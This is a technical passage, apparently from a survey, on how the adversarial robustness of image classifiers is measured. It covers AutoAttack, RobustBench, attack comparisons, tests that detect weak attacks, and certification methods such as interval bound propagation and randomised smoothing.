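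The choice of loss usually mattered more than the step-size rule. Across 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, average accuracy was 54.8% under the most effective ordinary PGD setting with cross-entropy loss. APGD lowered this only to 54.0% with the same loss, but to 48.5% with the DLR loss.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR loss, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn:

$$\text{targeted loss} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

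The denominator has to change because the original would keep the loss at exactly −1 whenever the target t was the third-highest class, leaving the attack no slope to follow. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version was more effective than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 cases, by up to 12.5 points.

The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image to estimate where the nearest misclassified point is. Doing this for every other class would take too much memory on ImageNet, so AutoAttack again uses nine target classes. FAB is unsuitable for randomised defences because its adversarial images lie on or very near the boundary, where a slightly different random draw can restore the correct prediction.

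The last attack, Square Attack, needs only the model's scores. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if it brings the model closer to a wrong answer, and repeats for up to 5,000 queries per image. Because it uses no gradients, it can succeed where gradient masking defeats the other three.

### More than fifty models tested again

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from recent leading conferences. AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same image. For the other, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and needed much more computation.

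The median drop was about 4 points, so the typical figure was slightly too high. But a substantial minority were badly wrong, with 13 models losing more than 10 points and 8 of those losing more than 30. The errors also put defences in the wrong order. One model's accuracy fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.5%, while that of Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 47.0% to 44.0%.

A selection of the results shows why the test needs four attacks. Each figure is the percentage of images still classified correctly.

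| Model | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Network with near-zero gradients, CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Regularised gradients (JARN), CIFAR-10 | 15.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
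| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

Every attack except APGD with the DLR loss failed badly on at least one model. On k-winners-take-all, even that attack was almost 12 points behind Square Attack, and FAB found no adversarial examples.

For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and scored the results over five runs. Accuracy fell in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven. ME-Net with adversarial training kept 26.3% accuracy, against 32% when Tramèr and colleagues used an attack designed for it. The two studies quote different original figures, so they may have tested different versions, but the comparison suggests that a good standard attack can sometimes match a tailored one.

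An MNIST model trained to be provably robust also provides a check on AutoAttack itself. The proof covers 93.32% of test images, and the model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of test images. This is strong evidence that AutoAttack is reliable, but only for one model on an easy dataset.

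The models were not a random sample, because some developers did not reply or could not supply a model or code. Developers who share their work may test it more carefully, in which case the typical error in the literature is larger than the error found here. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard of robust models evaluated with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* describes it as the most widely used standard benchmark of adversarial robustness, but notes that it has no ordinary models for comparison.

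The same perturbation limit applies to every model on a given leaderboard. For CIFAR-10 the limits are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2, and for ImageNet the limit is 4/255 under ℓ∞ on a fixed set of 5,000 images. Developers have to provide a public paper and the trained model, and the organisers run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a model they haven't received, but they mark the result as unverified.

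RobustBench excludes three kinds of model:

- **Models with zero gradients**, for example because they round their inputs. Attacks without gradients are usually weaker, and BPDA needs a replacement function chosen for each defence.
- **Randomised models.** Averaging gradients does not always produce a strong attack, and robust accuracy has a different meaning when the same image can get different answers.
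- **Models that run an optimisation loop on each input.** Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive. This rules out many of the test-time defences in the previous section.

Croce and colleagues argue that, without a proof, defences of these kinds often only make gradient attacks harder. They preferred a reliable ranking of some defences to an unreliable ranking of all of them, and said they would lift the restrictions once good standard tests existed. They acknowledge that the rules could discourage research on excluded designs. Because the rules exclude the defences most likely to have inflated figures, the leaderboard's good record is little evidence about them.

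AutoAttack can miss many adversarial examples even on the models it accepts. Croce and colleagues found that Square Attack lowered the accuracy of k-winners-take-all by more than 10 percentage points after the gradient attacks had finished, which suggested gradient masking. When they reran it with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a version of the same defence.

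After this case, AutoAttack gained an automatic warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. The leaderboard flags such results as potentially unreliable. At the time, k-winners-take-all was the only flagged model.

A separate column gives the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other valid attack. For the leading CIFAR-10 model in 2021, AutoAttack gave 66.58% and the best known figure was 66.56%. The lower figure came from the model's developers, who had added another standard attack.

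By June 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 was a very large adversarially trained network published by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) measured its robust accuracy as 74.1% with a lighter version of AutoAttack. Wang estimates that this version gives results about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, so the leaderboard figure would be roughly 73.6%. The best result had therefore risen by about 7 points in five years. The network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and it still misclassifies about a quarter of test images under changes too small for most people to notice.

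### How the settings change the score

A model's measured robustness depends much more on which attack is used than on AutoAttack's random starting points. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack four times on each of four models, varying the starting points, and the standard deviation was below 0.02 points for every model.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, developed a low-compute form of adversarial training that takes one gradient step per image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their method scored 51.31% under PGD with 50 steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Comparing the first figure with another paper's AutoAttack result would overrate the method by almost 9 points. The same tests included a network trained only on FGSM images, which had 84.89% clean accuracy but 0.00% under AutoAttack. Networks trained this way can learn to resist only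 FGSM.

Readers cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every PGD result. In Croce and Hein's tests, the gap between APGD with cross-entropy and the full AutoAttack was 0.7 points for Mądry and colleagues' network, 8.7 points for another form of adversarial training and 35 points for a third. The gap is largest for models whose gradients are least useful under cross-entropy, so a test that uses only that loss overstates their robustness most.

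Wang saved computing time by using 2,500 of the 10,000 test images, running 40 steps instead of 100, and leaving out FAB. The estimated half-point effect of these changes is plausible for established models, since FAB rarely adds much to the DLR attack on them. But with 2,500 images, the 95% interval around 74.1% is about ±1.7 points, more than three times the estimated effect.

The half-point estimate comes from ordinary networks and may also not apply to Wang's own defence, which replaces a network's final layer with one that measures distances to typical examples of each class. This raised the leading model's score from 74.1% to 76.4%. Both scores come from the same images, so the comparison is more precise than the interval suggests. But the new layer relies partly on the network's current predictions for a whole batch of images, so a tiny change to an image can make the layer's output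 jump. Wang recognised that this obstructs gradient attacks and added attacks on two smoother substitutes, as well as Square Attack. Even so, using fewer steps could weaken an attack more on a model with sudden jumps than on an ordinary network.

### Comparing the attacks

A fixed test should contain the best available attacks, but papers that propose attacks have the same weakness as papers that propose defences. The attack's developers choose the models, settings and amount of computation for the comparison. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 attacks under equal conditions, using 102 implementations from popular software libraries and the original developers.

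They limited queries, counting every forward and backward pass through the model. Counting steps would be unfair, because one step can take two passes in one attack and many more in another. Their software also recorded the best adversarial example each attack found at any point. Many implementations return only the last image, even if an earlier one was better.

To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues plot accuracy against the perturbation budget. A stronger attack lowers the curve sooner and so leaves a smaller area, A, underneath. They compare it with a combined attack that takes the smallest successful change found by any of the attacks for each image:

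$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

Here ρ is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the combined attack reduces accuracy to zero. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10 colour steps, so ρε₀ is 9. If the area is 3 for the combined attack and 4.5 for the attack being scored, that attack's optimality is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3) = 0.75. A score of 1 means no other attack in the comparison did better on any image, though smaller changes that none of the attacks found may exist.

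Only a few attacks outperformed the rest. Different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, and Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors, some of which stopped an attack from running properly. A paper that names its attack but not the software it used therefore doesn't fully describe its test.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used the same measure to build alternatives to AutoAttack. They combined attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest successful change. One run of such an attack estimates robust accuracy at every budget ε, because an image counts as robust at ε if the smallest change found is larger than ε. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly assigns more queries to whichever attack improves the combined result most per extra query, so testers can choose how much computation to spend.

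They tested the combinations on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences not used to build them. Under ℓ2, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 defences with 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under ℓ1, which limits the total size of the changes, it did so on 8 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. Under ℓ∞, the norm that most papers use, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 10. AutoAttack therefore remains useful under ℓ∞, and running both would give a tighter upper bound on robustness than running either alone.

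Their results also cast doubt on rankings at a single budget. A model that leads at 8/255 may trail at 12/255 if its accuracy falls faster. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places.

They propose ranking models by how far their whole curve lies below the best accuracy that any tested model achieves at each budget. This avoids choosing a single ε, but the score depends on which other models are compared and includes budgets that may not matter for a particular use. Showing the curves themselves avoids both problems.

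### When defences adapt to the test

A developer who knows that everyone will use AutoAttack can, without any dishonesty, end up designing a defence that resists only AutoAttack. Someone who tries twenty versions of a defence and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score will tend to choose a version on which AutoAttack works badly. The dummy-class defence shows how large the resulting error can be, whatever its developers intended. A tailored attack cut its score to half of what AutoAttack had measured.

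RobustBench anticipated this problem. It describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, invites anyone to submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and puts the result in the column for best known accuracy. It also argues that AutoAttack is accurate enough in most cases without an adaptive attack when the three kinds of model are excluded.

The weakness in this reply is that someone has to try the other attacks. Croce and colleagues themselves criticised an earlier site, RobustML, for relying entirely on attacks submitted by outsiders, which came in too rarely. RobustBench guarantees at least an AutoAttack result for each model, but a model's best known figure may still match AutoAttack's only because nobody has tried anything else.

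The automatic warning does not fully close this gap either. It detects defences that block gradients but do not stop random search. The dummy-class defence misleads any attack that only tries to push the true class below some other class, including Square Attack. Such a defence could pass all four attacks without triggering the warning.

The objection is much weaker for standard adversarial training. Many researchers have tried new attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Croce and colleagues reported that, on a separate leaderboard ranking attacks on that network, the best attack was only 0.03 points ahead of the second best. The leading models are larger and better-trained versions of the same method, so their scores are probably close to their true robustness. A high AutoAttack score is much weaker evidence for a defence that works in a new way, because nobody designed the four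 attacks to test it.

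## Experiments that test the attack instead of the defence

Researchers can check whether an attack suits a new kind of defence by running it on a similar model known to have adversarial examples. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the real defence is not evidence of robustness.

Such models can be built so that standard attacks find nothing. For *SoundnessBench* (2024), researchers trained 26 networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while classifying most other inputs correctly, which kept the planted errors hidden from attacks. They wanted to find bugs in programs that prove robustness, since nobody knows the right answer for most of the hard cases used to test these programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a set of such problems.

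### Planting an adversarial example

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare a robustness claim to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a critic should be able to reject an evaluation without breaking the defence.

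Their binarization test turns a defended classifier into a two-class model with a known adversarial example. For each test image, it has five steps:

1. Keep the feature extractor, which is every layer of the network except the last.
2. Draw random points around the image. Most of the experiments used 999 inner points, which stay at least 5% short of the budget, and one edge point, which changes every value by the full budget, up or down.
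3. Train a new last layer, called a readout, on the extractor's outputs. The unaltered image and the inner points belong to class 0 and the edge point to class 1.
4. Check that the readout separates the two classes perfectly, and skip the image if it doesn't. If it does, the edge point is within the budget and changes the answer, so it is an adversarial example.
5. Run the defence's original attack on the new model and record whether it finds any permitted image in class 1.

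The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and required a score of at least 0.95. They also rescaled the readout so its logits covered about the same range as the original logits, because some attacks fail on very large or very small logits.

The invented rounding defence from an earlier section illustrates the test. It rounds a pixel to the nearest multiple of 10, the pixel starts at 100, and the attacker may change it by up to 8. The rounding serves as the feature extractor. Suppose the inner points are 96, 98, 103 and 104, which all round to 100, and the edge point is 108, which rounds to 110. A readout that puts rounded values above 109 in class 1 separates the edge point from the inner points. PGD starts at 100, where the gradient is zero, so it never moves and fails the test even though 108 would fool the model.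 With BPDA, which treats the slope of the rounding as 1, the attack succeeds by reaching 106, which rounds to 110.

### How hard the test should be

If a test is too easy, even a weak attack can pass it. To check for this, Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random attack, which tries random permitted changes without using information about the model. In the rounding example, any value above 105 changes the answer, so each random guess between 92 and 108 has a 3 in 16 chance of success. At least one of twenty guesses succeeds about 98% of the time, so passing this test would not show that an attack is effective. Guessing is much less effective on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, but it still sometimes works. In the experiments, the random attack tried 200 points inside the permitted region and 200 at its corners.

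The tester can make the test harder by adding inner points or easier by adding edge points. Moving the readout's dividing line closer to the planted point also makes the test harder, because it leaves less room for other adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues tried this on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues. The defence's accuracy was 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under an automatic version of PGD, and 0.71% under FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change. As the line moved closer, the test scores of the two PGD attacks fell while FAB's stayed at 1.0, so the test correctly identified FAB as the strongest attack.

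A test can also be too hard, because the planted example may be more difficult to find than those in the real defence. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest settings and relaxing them until the attack succeeds almost every time. To pass, the attack must reach that success rate and should also clearly beat the random attack at the same settings. Relaxing the settings gives testers some freedom to adjust the test in their own favour, so an attack's score means little without the random attack's score for comparison.

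### Two tests for detectors

Defences with a detector need a second test. In the regular test, the tester redraws the edge point until the detector accepts it. But the developers tuned the detector for the original ten-class problem, and it may reject almost nothing on the new two-class problem. An attack that ignores the detector could then pass the regular test.

An attack must pass both the original test and the inverted test, which swaps the detector's answers. The planted point is now one that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find an image that changes the classifier's answer and that the detector rejects. An attack that takes the detector into account can do this as easily as before. One that ignores the detector will succeed only if the detector happens to reject its images.

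### Eleven failures in thirteen evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, including three with detectors. Eleven of the evaluations scored below 0.95. Later attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues then broke the other two.

One was a training method that Sarkar and colleagues proposed in *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021). Their attack scored 0.04 on the test, meaning it found the planted example for only 4% of images. The cause was an error in how the evaluation code handled batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network using their average and spread. These statistics come from the current batch of images during training but should stay fixed afterwards. The code had not frozen them, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. Zimmermann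 and colleagues froze the statistics and increased the PGD steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%. They report only the combined effect of the two changes, so the fall may not be entirely due to batch normalisation.

The other was ML-LOO, a detector by Yang and colleagues. The original attack targeted only the classifier, and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that also targets the detector, by making the image's inner features resemble those of an ordinary image. This attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

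These two cases are the best evidence for the test, because it indicated a problem before anyone had broken the defences. In the other cases, Zimmermann and colleagues already knew that the original figures were wrong. All thirteen original evaluations turned out to be flawed, so the study does not show how often the test would wrongly reject a sound one.

The stronger attacks that broke the thirteen defences provide a partial check on the test. Nine passed and four failed. A failing result may be correct, since an attack can break a defence and still miss adversarial examples. One of the four was the attack on mixup inference by Tramèr and colleagues, who had said it could be improved. The 43.9% accuracy measured under this attack may therefore still be too high.

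### Why an attack can pass and still be wrong

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, of a defence by Sen and colleagues, the attack worked properly, but the code gave it the model's own predictions as labels instead of the true classes. Suppose the model mistakes a cat for a dog. The attack then pushes the image away from "dog", and if the answer becomes "cat", the evaluation counts the image as robust, although the model had misclassified it before the attack. The test can't reveal this error because the two-class model always classifies the unaltered image correctly, so the predicted and true labels are the same.

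The other was the evaluation of Zhang and Wang's defence. The random attack succeeded on over 75% of images even with 9,999 inner points, so the test was too easy to expose a weak attack. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that many more inner points would have made the test hard enough.

The test can also miss a weak attack because it replaces the model's last layer. The dummy-class defence described at the start misleads standard attacks through the extra classes in its output. A two-class readout would remove those classes, so a standard attack might pass the test and still fail on the real defence. Testers would also have to change AutoAttack before running it on a two-class model, because its DLR loss needs at least three logits. Zimmermann and colleagues say that developers of unusual defences should design their own tests. They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a credible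 evaluation.

### Six signs of a failing attack

The binarization test shows that an attack is too weak, but not why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for the cause by monitoring the attack as it runs. They define six warning signs, each with a suggested remedy:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
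| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10%, on average, at 100 points very close to the image | Average over random changes (EOT) |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that is not one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more or larger steps |
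| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Use a different loss |

For incomplete optimisation, the program records the best loss found so far, L̂, after each of n steps and computes

$$D = \frac{|\hat{L}^{(n)}-\hat{L}^{(n-10)}|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)}-\min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}$$

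The warning appears if D is at least 1%. For example, if the best loss rises from 1 to 4 over 50 steps, and from 3.8 to 4 in the last ten, D is 0.2/3, or about 7%. The warning would appear because the attack was still making progress when it stopped.

Testers check for the first two problems on a small sample before the main attack, since bad gradients would make running it pointless. After the attack, they check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, fix any they find, and repeat the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and none of these problems appear, they try removing the limit on how much it can change an image. Without that limit, an attacker can turn any image into a picture of something else, so a failure at this stage must come from a flaw in the attack.

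Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on defences whose original evaluations were flawed, using 100 images for each defence. The figures below are robust accuracies. APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack, is listed separately for each of its two losses.

| Defence | Original type of attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
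| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained to disagree | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on how answers change near the image | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Detector with an extra class for rejected images | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. As controls, Pintor and colleagues also used 100-step PGD to attack an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. The attacks reduced accuracy to 0% and 48%, respectively, and triggered no indicators. For k-winners-take-all, two indicators were still triggered after the remedies, so the 9% was probably still too high. The stronger attack by Tramèr and colleagues also suggests this.

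Neither APGD loss was reliable across all six defences. Cross-entropy failed on defensive distillation, and DLR did badly on both detectors. The detector in the last row often produced almost equal logits, which made the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small. Four of that detector's developers also co-wrote Pintor's paper, which was the first to show that the detector's evaluation was faulty.

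Most of these faults were already known, and Pintor and colleagues set the two numerical thresholds using the same models. The results therefore show that the indicators can explain past errors, but they are weaker evidence that the indicators would detect new kinds of error.

The indicators can also raise alarms that are hard to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six other published robust models, several of them listed on RobustBench. With no limit on how much it could change an image, the attack still failed on two to five of ten images for five models, and on all ten for the sixth. They concluded that all six robustness figures were unreliable, but they did not show lower accuracy within the 8/255 budget for any of the models. An attack that gets stuck when changes are unlimited may still search a small region well, so these alarms are a reason to try other attacks rather than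 evidence that the models are weak.

### Faults in attack software

Pintor and colleagues found the silent success fault in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. They point out that many defences were probably tested with this code and should be retested.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, list unverified implementations among the main causes of unreliable robustness claims. In the AttackBench comparison of attacks, Cinà and colleagues measured an optimality of 90.9% for the original APGD code on CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, but only about 26% for the version in ART. By default, ART's version started from five random points instead of one, which used up the limit of 2,000 queries before the attack could look for smaller changes. Restarts usually help when there is enough computation, so the low score partly reflects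 that limit.

A library's version of an attack sometimes outperforms the original code. On ImageNet under ℓ2, the original APGD scored 36.2%, while the AdvLib library's version scored 95.9%. The original used a cross-entropy loss, whereas AdvLib used DLR by default.

### Following the attack step by step

Changes in an attack's behaviour can reveal gradient masking that is not visible in accuracy figures. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) tracked two measures of how the attack converges during training with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. In unstable training runs, both measures changed sharply at the same point, while accuracy under ten-step PGD barely moved.

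It is less clear whether such measures can rank different models. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes. One had ordinary training and the others had adversarial training with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Accuracy under PGD with three restarts was:

| Training | No attack | Attack at ε = 0.1 | Attack at ε = 0.2 |
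|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

For 3,000 correctly classified images per network, Durgule tracked the loss, how closely each gradient's direction matched that of the previous gradient, and the step at which the network first misclassified the image. The two adversarially trained networks ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracy at ε = 0.2 differed by 60 points. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness, and that the step of first misclassification is a better one.

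The data do not support the conclusion about loss. Durgule measured the losses at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies of the two networks differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar losses. A fair test would have compared losses at ε = 0.2.

The result for gradient direction is more convincing. At the first step, the average match was 0.76 for one network and 0.20 for the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Two networks with nearly equal robustness at ε = 0.1 can therefore differ greatly on this measure. The third measure succeeds partly by definition, because the share of images that never fail is itself the accuracy under that attack. The study also covers only one small architecture and one dataset.

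### Canaries in the training data

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) plant weak points in a model during training and then look for them. Privacy researchers similarly add unusual records, called canaries, to the training data and test whether the trained model reveals them.

Here a canary is an ordinary training image with a wrong label. To choose the images, Jung and Szyller first train a reference model on the unaltered data. For each image they compute the lead m of the true class's logit over the runner-up's, and estimate how far an attacker could reduce it:

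$$s(x) = m(x) - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$$

The second term is the most the lead could fall if the model were linear. The two-pixel classifier at the start has a lead of 16 − 2a − b. With a budget of 8, its score is 16 − 8 × (2 + 1) = −8, which is the lead after the FGSM attack. Jung and Szyller pick the images with the lowest scores, relabel each as its runner-up class, and train the defended model on the altered data.

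Jung and Szyller then keep only the canaries whose wrong labels the trained model has learned. For each one, they run 20 steps of PGD within the usual budget of 8/255 to try to restore the true label. In the main experiment, 1% of CIFAR-10's training images (500) were canaries, and the defence was standard adversarial training. The model learned the wrong label for 67.4% of them (337). PGD restored the true label for 91.10% of those, while an ordinary attack on correctly classified test images succeeded 36.82% of the time. They take this gap as evidence that standard evaluation misses systematic weaknesses.

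The two percentages are not comparable, because the ordinary attack turns a right answer into a wrong one and the canary attack does the reverse. If the model calls a picture of a cat a dog, changing its answer to "cat" should be easier, since the picture still shows a cat and the model has learned to recognise cats from nearly all the other training images. The canaries are also training images, chosen because they seemed easy to flip, whereas the ordinary figure covers all correctly classified test images.

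Jung and Szyller's own control experiments help to separate these explanations. Each row below starts with 500 training images:

| Images | Model gives the chosen wrong label | True label restored, among those |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries chosen by score, runner-up label | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| Canaries chosen at random, runner-up label | 13.4% | 85.1% |
| Canaries chosen at random, random wrong label | 3.0% | 80.0% |
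| Unaltered images matched to the first group | 23.8% | 99.2% |

Choosing images near the decision boundary explains little of the gap, since randomly chosen canaries are almost as easy to restore. However, the model learned only 15 of the canaries in the third row, so the 80% figure is very imprecise. The last row is the most informative because its images kept their true labels during training, yet the model still mistook 119 of them for the runner-up class. PGD corrected 118 of these. Ordinary mistakes are therefore at least as easy to reverse as planted ones, and the 91.10% mostly reflects how close the model's wrong answers are to the right ones. Robust accuracy already counts such images as errors, so the canary result is no reason to lower it.

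The recovery rate also depends on how firmly the model has memorised the wrong labels. In a separate experiment, showing the model ten copies of each canary instead of one raised the share it learned from 25.0% to 60.2%, but lowered the share that PGD could restore from 65.6% to 35.9%. This may be why TRADES, which learned 98% of its canaries, had a recovery rate of only 64.3%. TRADES would look much stronger than standard adversarial training if judged by that figure, although its robust accuracy was slightly lower (49.8%, compared with 51.3%).

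Canaries also differ from the planted examples in the binarization test because nobody knows in advance whether a permitted change can restore the true label. When PGD fails on a canary, the cause may again be either the model or the attack. The canaries must also be in the training data, so the audit needs a newly trained model and cannot test one a developer has already published. A more comparable experiment would measure how often the attack makes the model misclassify images that it originally classified correctly with equally low scores.

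## Mathematical guarantees of robustness and their errors

A proof of robustness covers every permitted change to an input, so certified accuracy, the lower limit on robust accuracy, does not depend on how well anyone searches for adversarial examples. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that robustness and provability are separate properties. A model can be hard to fool even if there is no practical way to prove it, and one that is easy to analyse may change its answer after a tiny perturbation. A proof shows only that the model's answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only images that the model also classifies correctly.

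### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take, one layer at a time. Take an invented network with two pixels and two neurons, where a and b are the changes to the pixels, each between −2 and 2. The neurons' outputs are

u = max(0, 9 + a + b) and v = max(0, 4 + a − b),

and the true class leads by u − v. IBP finds that u lies between 5 and 13 and v between 0 and 8. The lead could therefore be as low as 5 − 8 = −3, and the proof fails.

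The network is in fact robust. Neither sum drops below zero, so the lead equals (9 + a + b) − (4 + a − b) = 5 + 2b, which is at least 1. IBP could not prove this because it combined the lowest u, which requires a = −2, with the highest v, which requires a = 2. With a budget of 1 instead of 2, u is at least 7 and v at most 6, and the proof succeeds.

Tighter methods carry formulas through the network instead of ranges, so the two a's would cancel. In larger networks, some neurons may switch on or off within the permitted region, so the formulas become approximations. A complete verifier, which always finds either a proof or a counterexample, has to work through the combinations of on and off states for these neurons, and in the worst case the number of combinations grows exponentially.

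The ranges in IBP widen with every layer, so it proves almost nothing about an ordinary deep network. Developers therefore train networks to be easier to verify with IBP, by minimising a loss computed from the worst ends of the ranges. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that training on tighter bounds consistently gives worse results than training on IBP's looser ones, probably because the tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise. The best recent methods combine IBP with adversarial training.

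### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, treats the network as a black box. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) use Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and derive a guarantee from the vote. If the top class wins with probability at least p, no change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the answer, where

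$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the distribution below it. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is about 0.58.

The formula describes the worst case, a flat boundary between two classes. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the "cat" side, a flat boundary is 2.33σ from the image. Moving the image that far towards the boundary leaves "cat" with only half the votes. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary lets an attacker succeed with a smaller change.

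Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the tester estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit. The certificate is called probabilistic because, with a small probability α, a lucky sample puts this limit above the true p, and the radius may then be too large. For example, if α is 0.001 and the model classifies 9,930 of 10,000 copies as "cat", the lower limit for p is about 0.99. At this α, about ten of 10,000 test images could receive false certificates. Jung and Szyller did not find any false certificates when they attacked the canaries in their smoothed models.

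The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all n copies get the same answer, the lower limit for p is only α to the power 1/n:

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower limit for p | Radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

More noise would raise the cap but also obscure more of the image. Readers can check published figures against the table. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, which the vote can certify. It also reports 8.52% at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25, but the vote alone would need about 10¹⁶ copies to certify that radius. The 8.52% figure can therefore be valid only if the proof uses some other property of the network.

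The certificate also applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. Near the edge of the radius, that vote may be almost tied, so a deployed system that samples a few hundred copies can still return the wrong answer.

### Certified and measured accuracy

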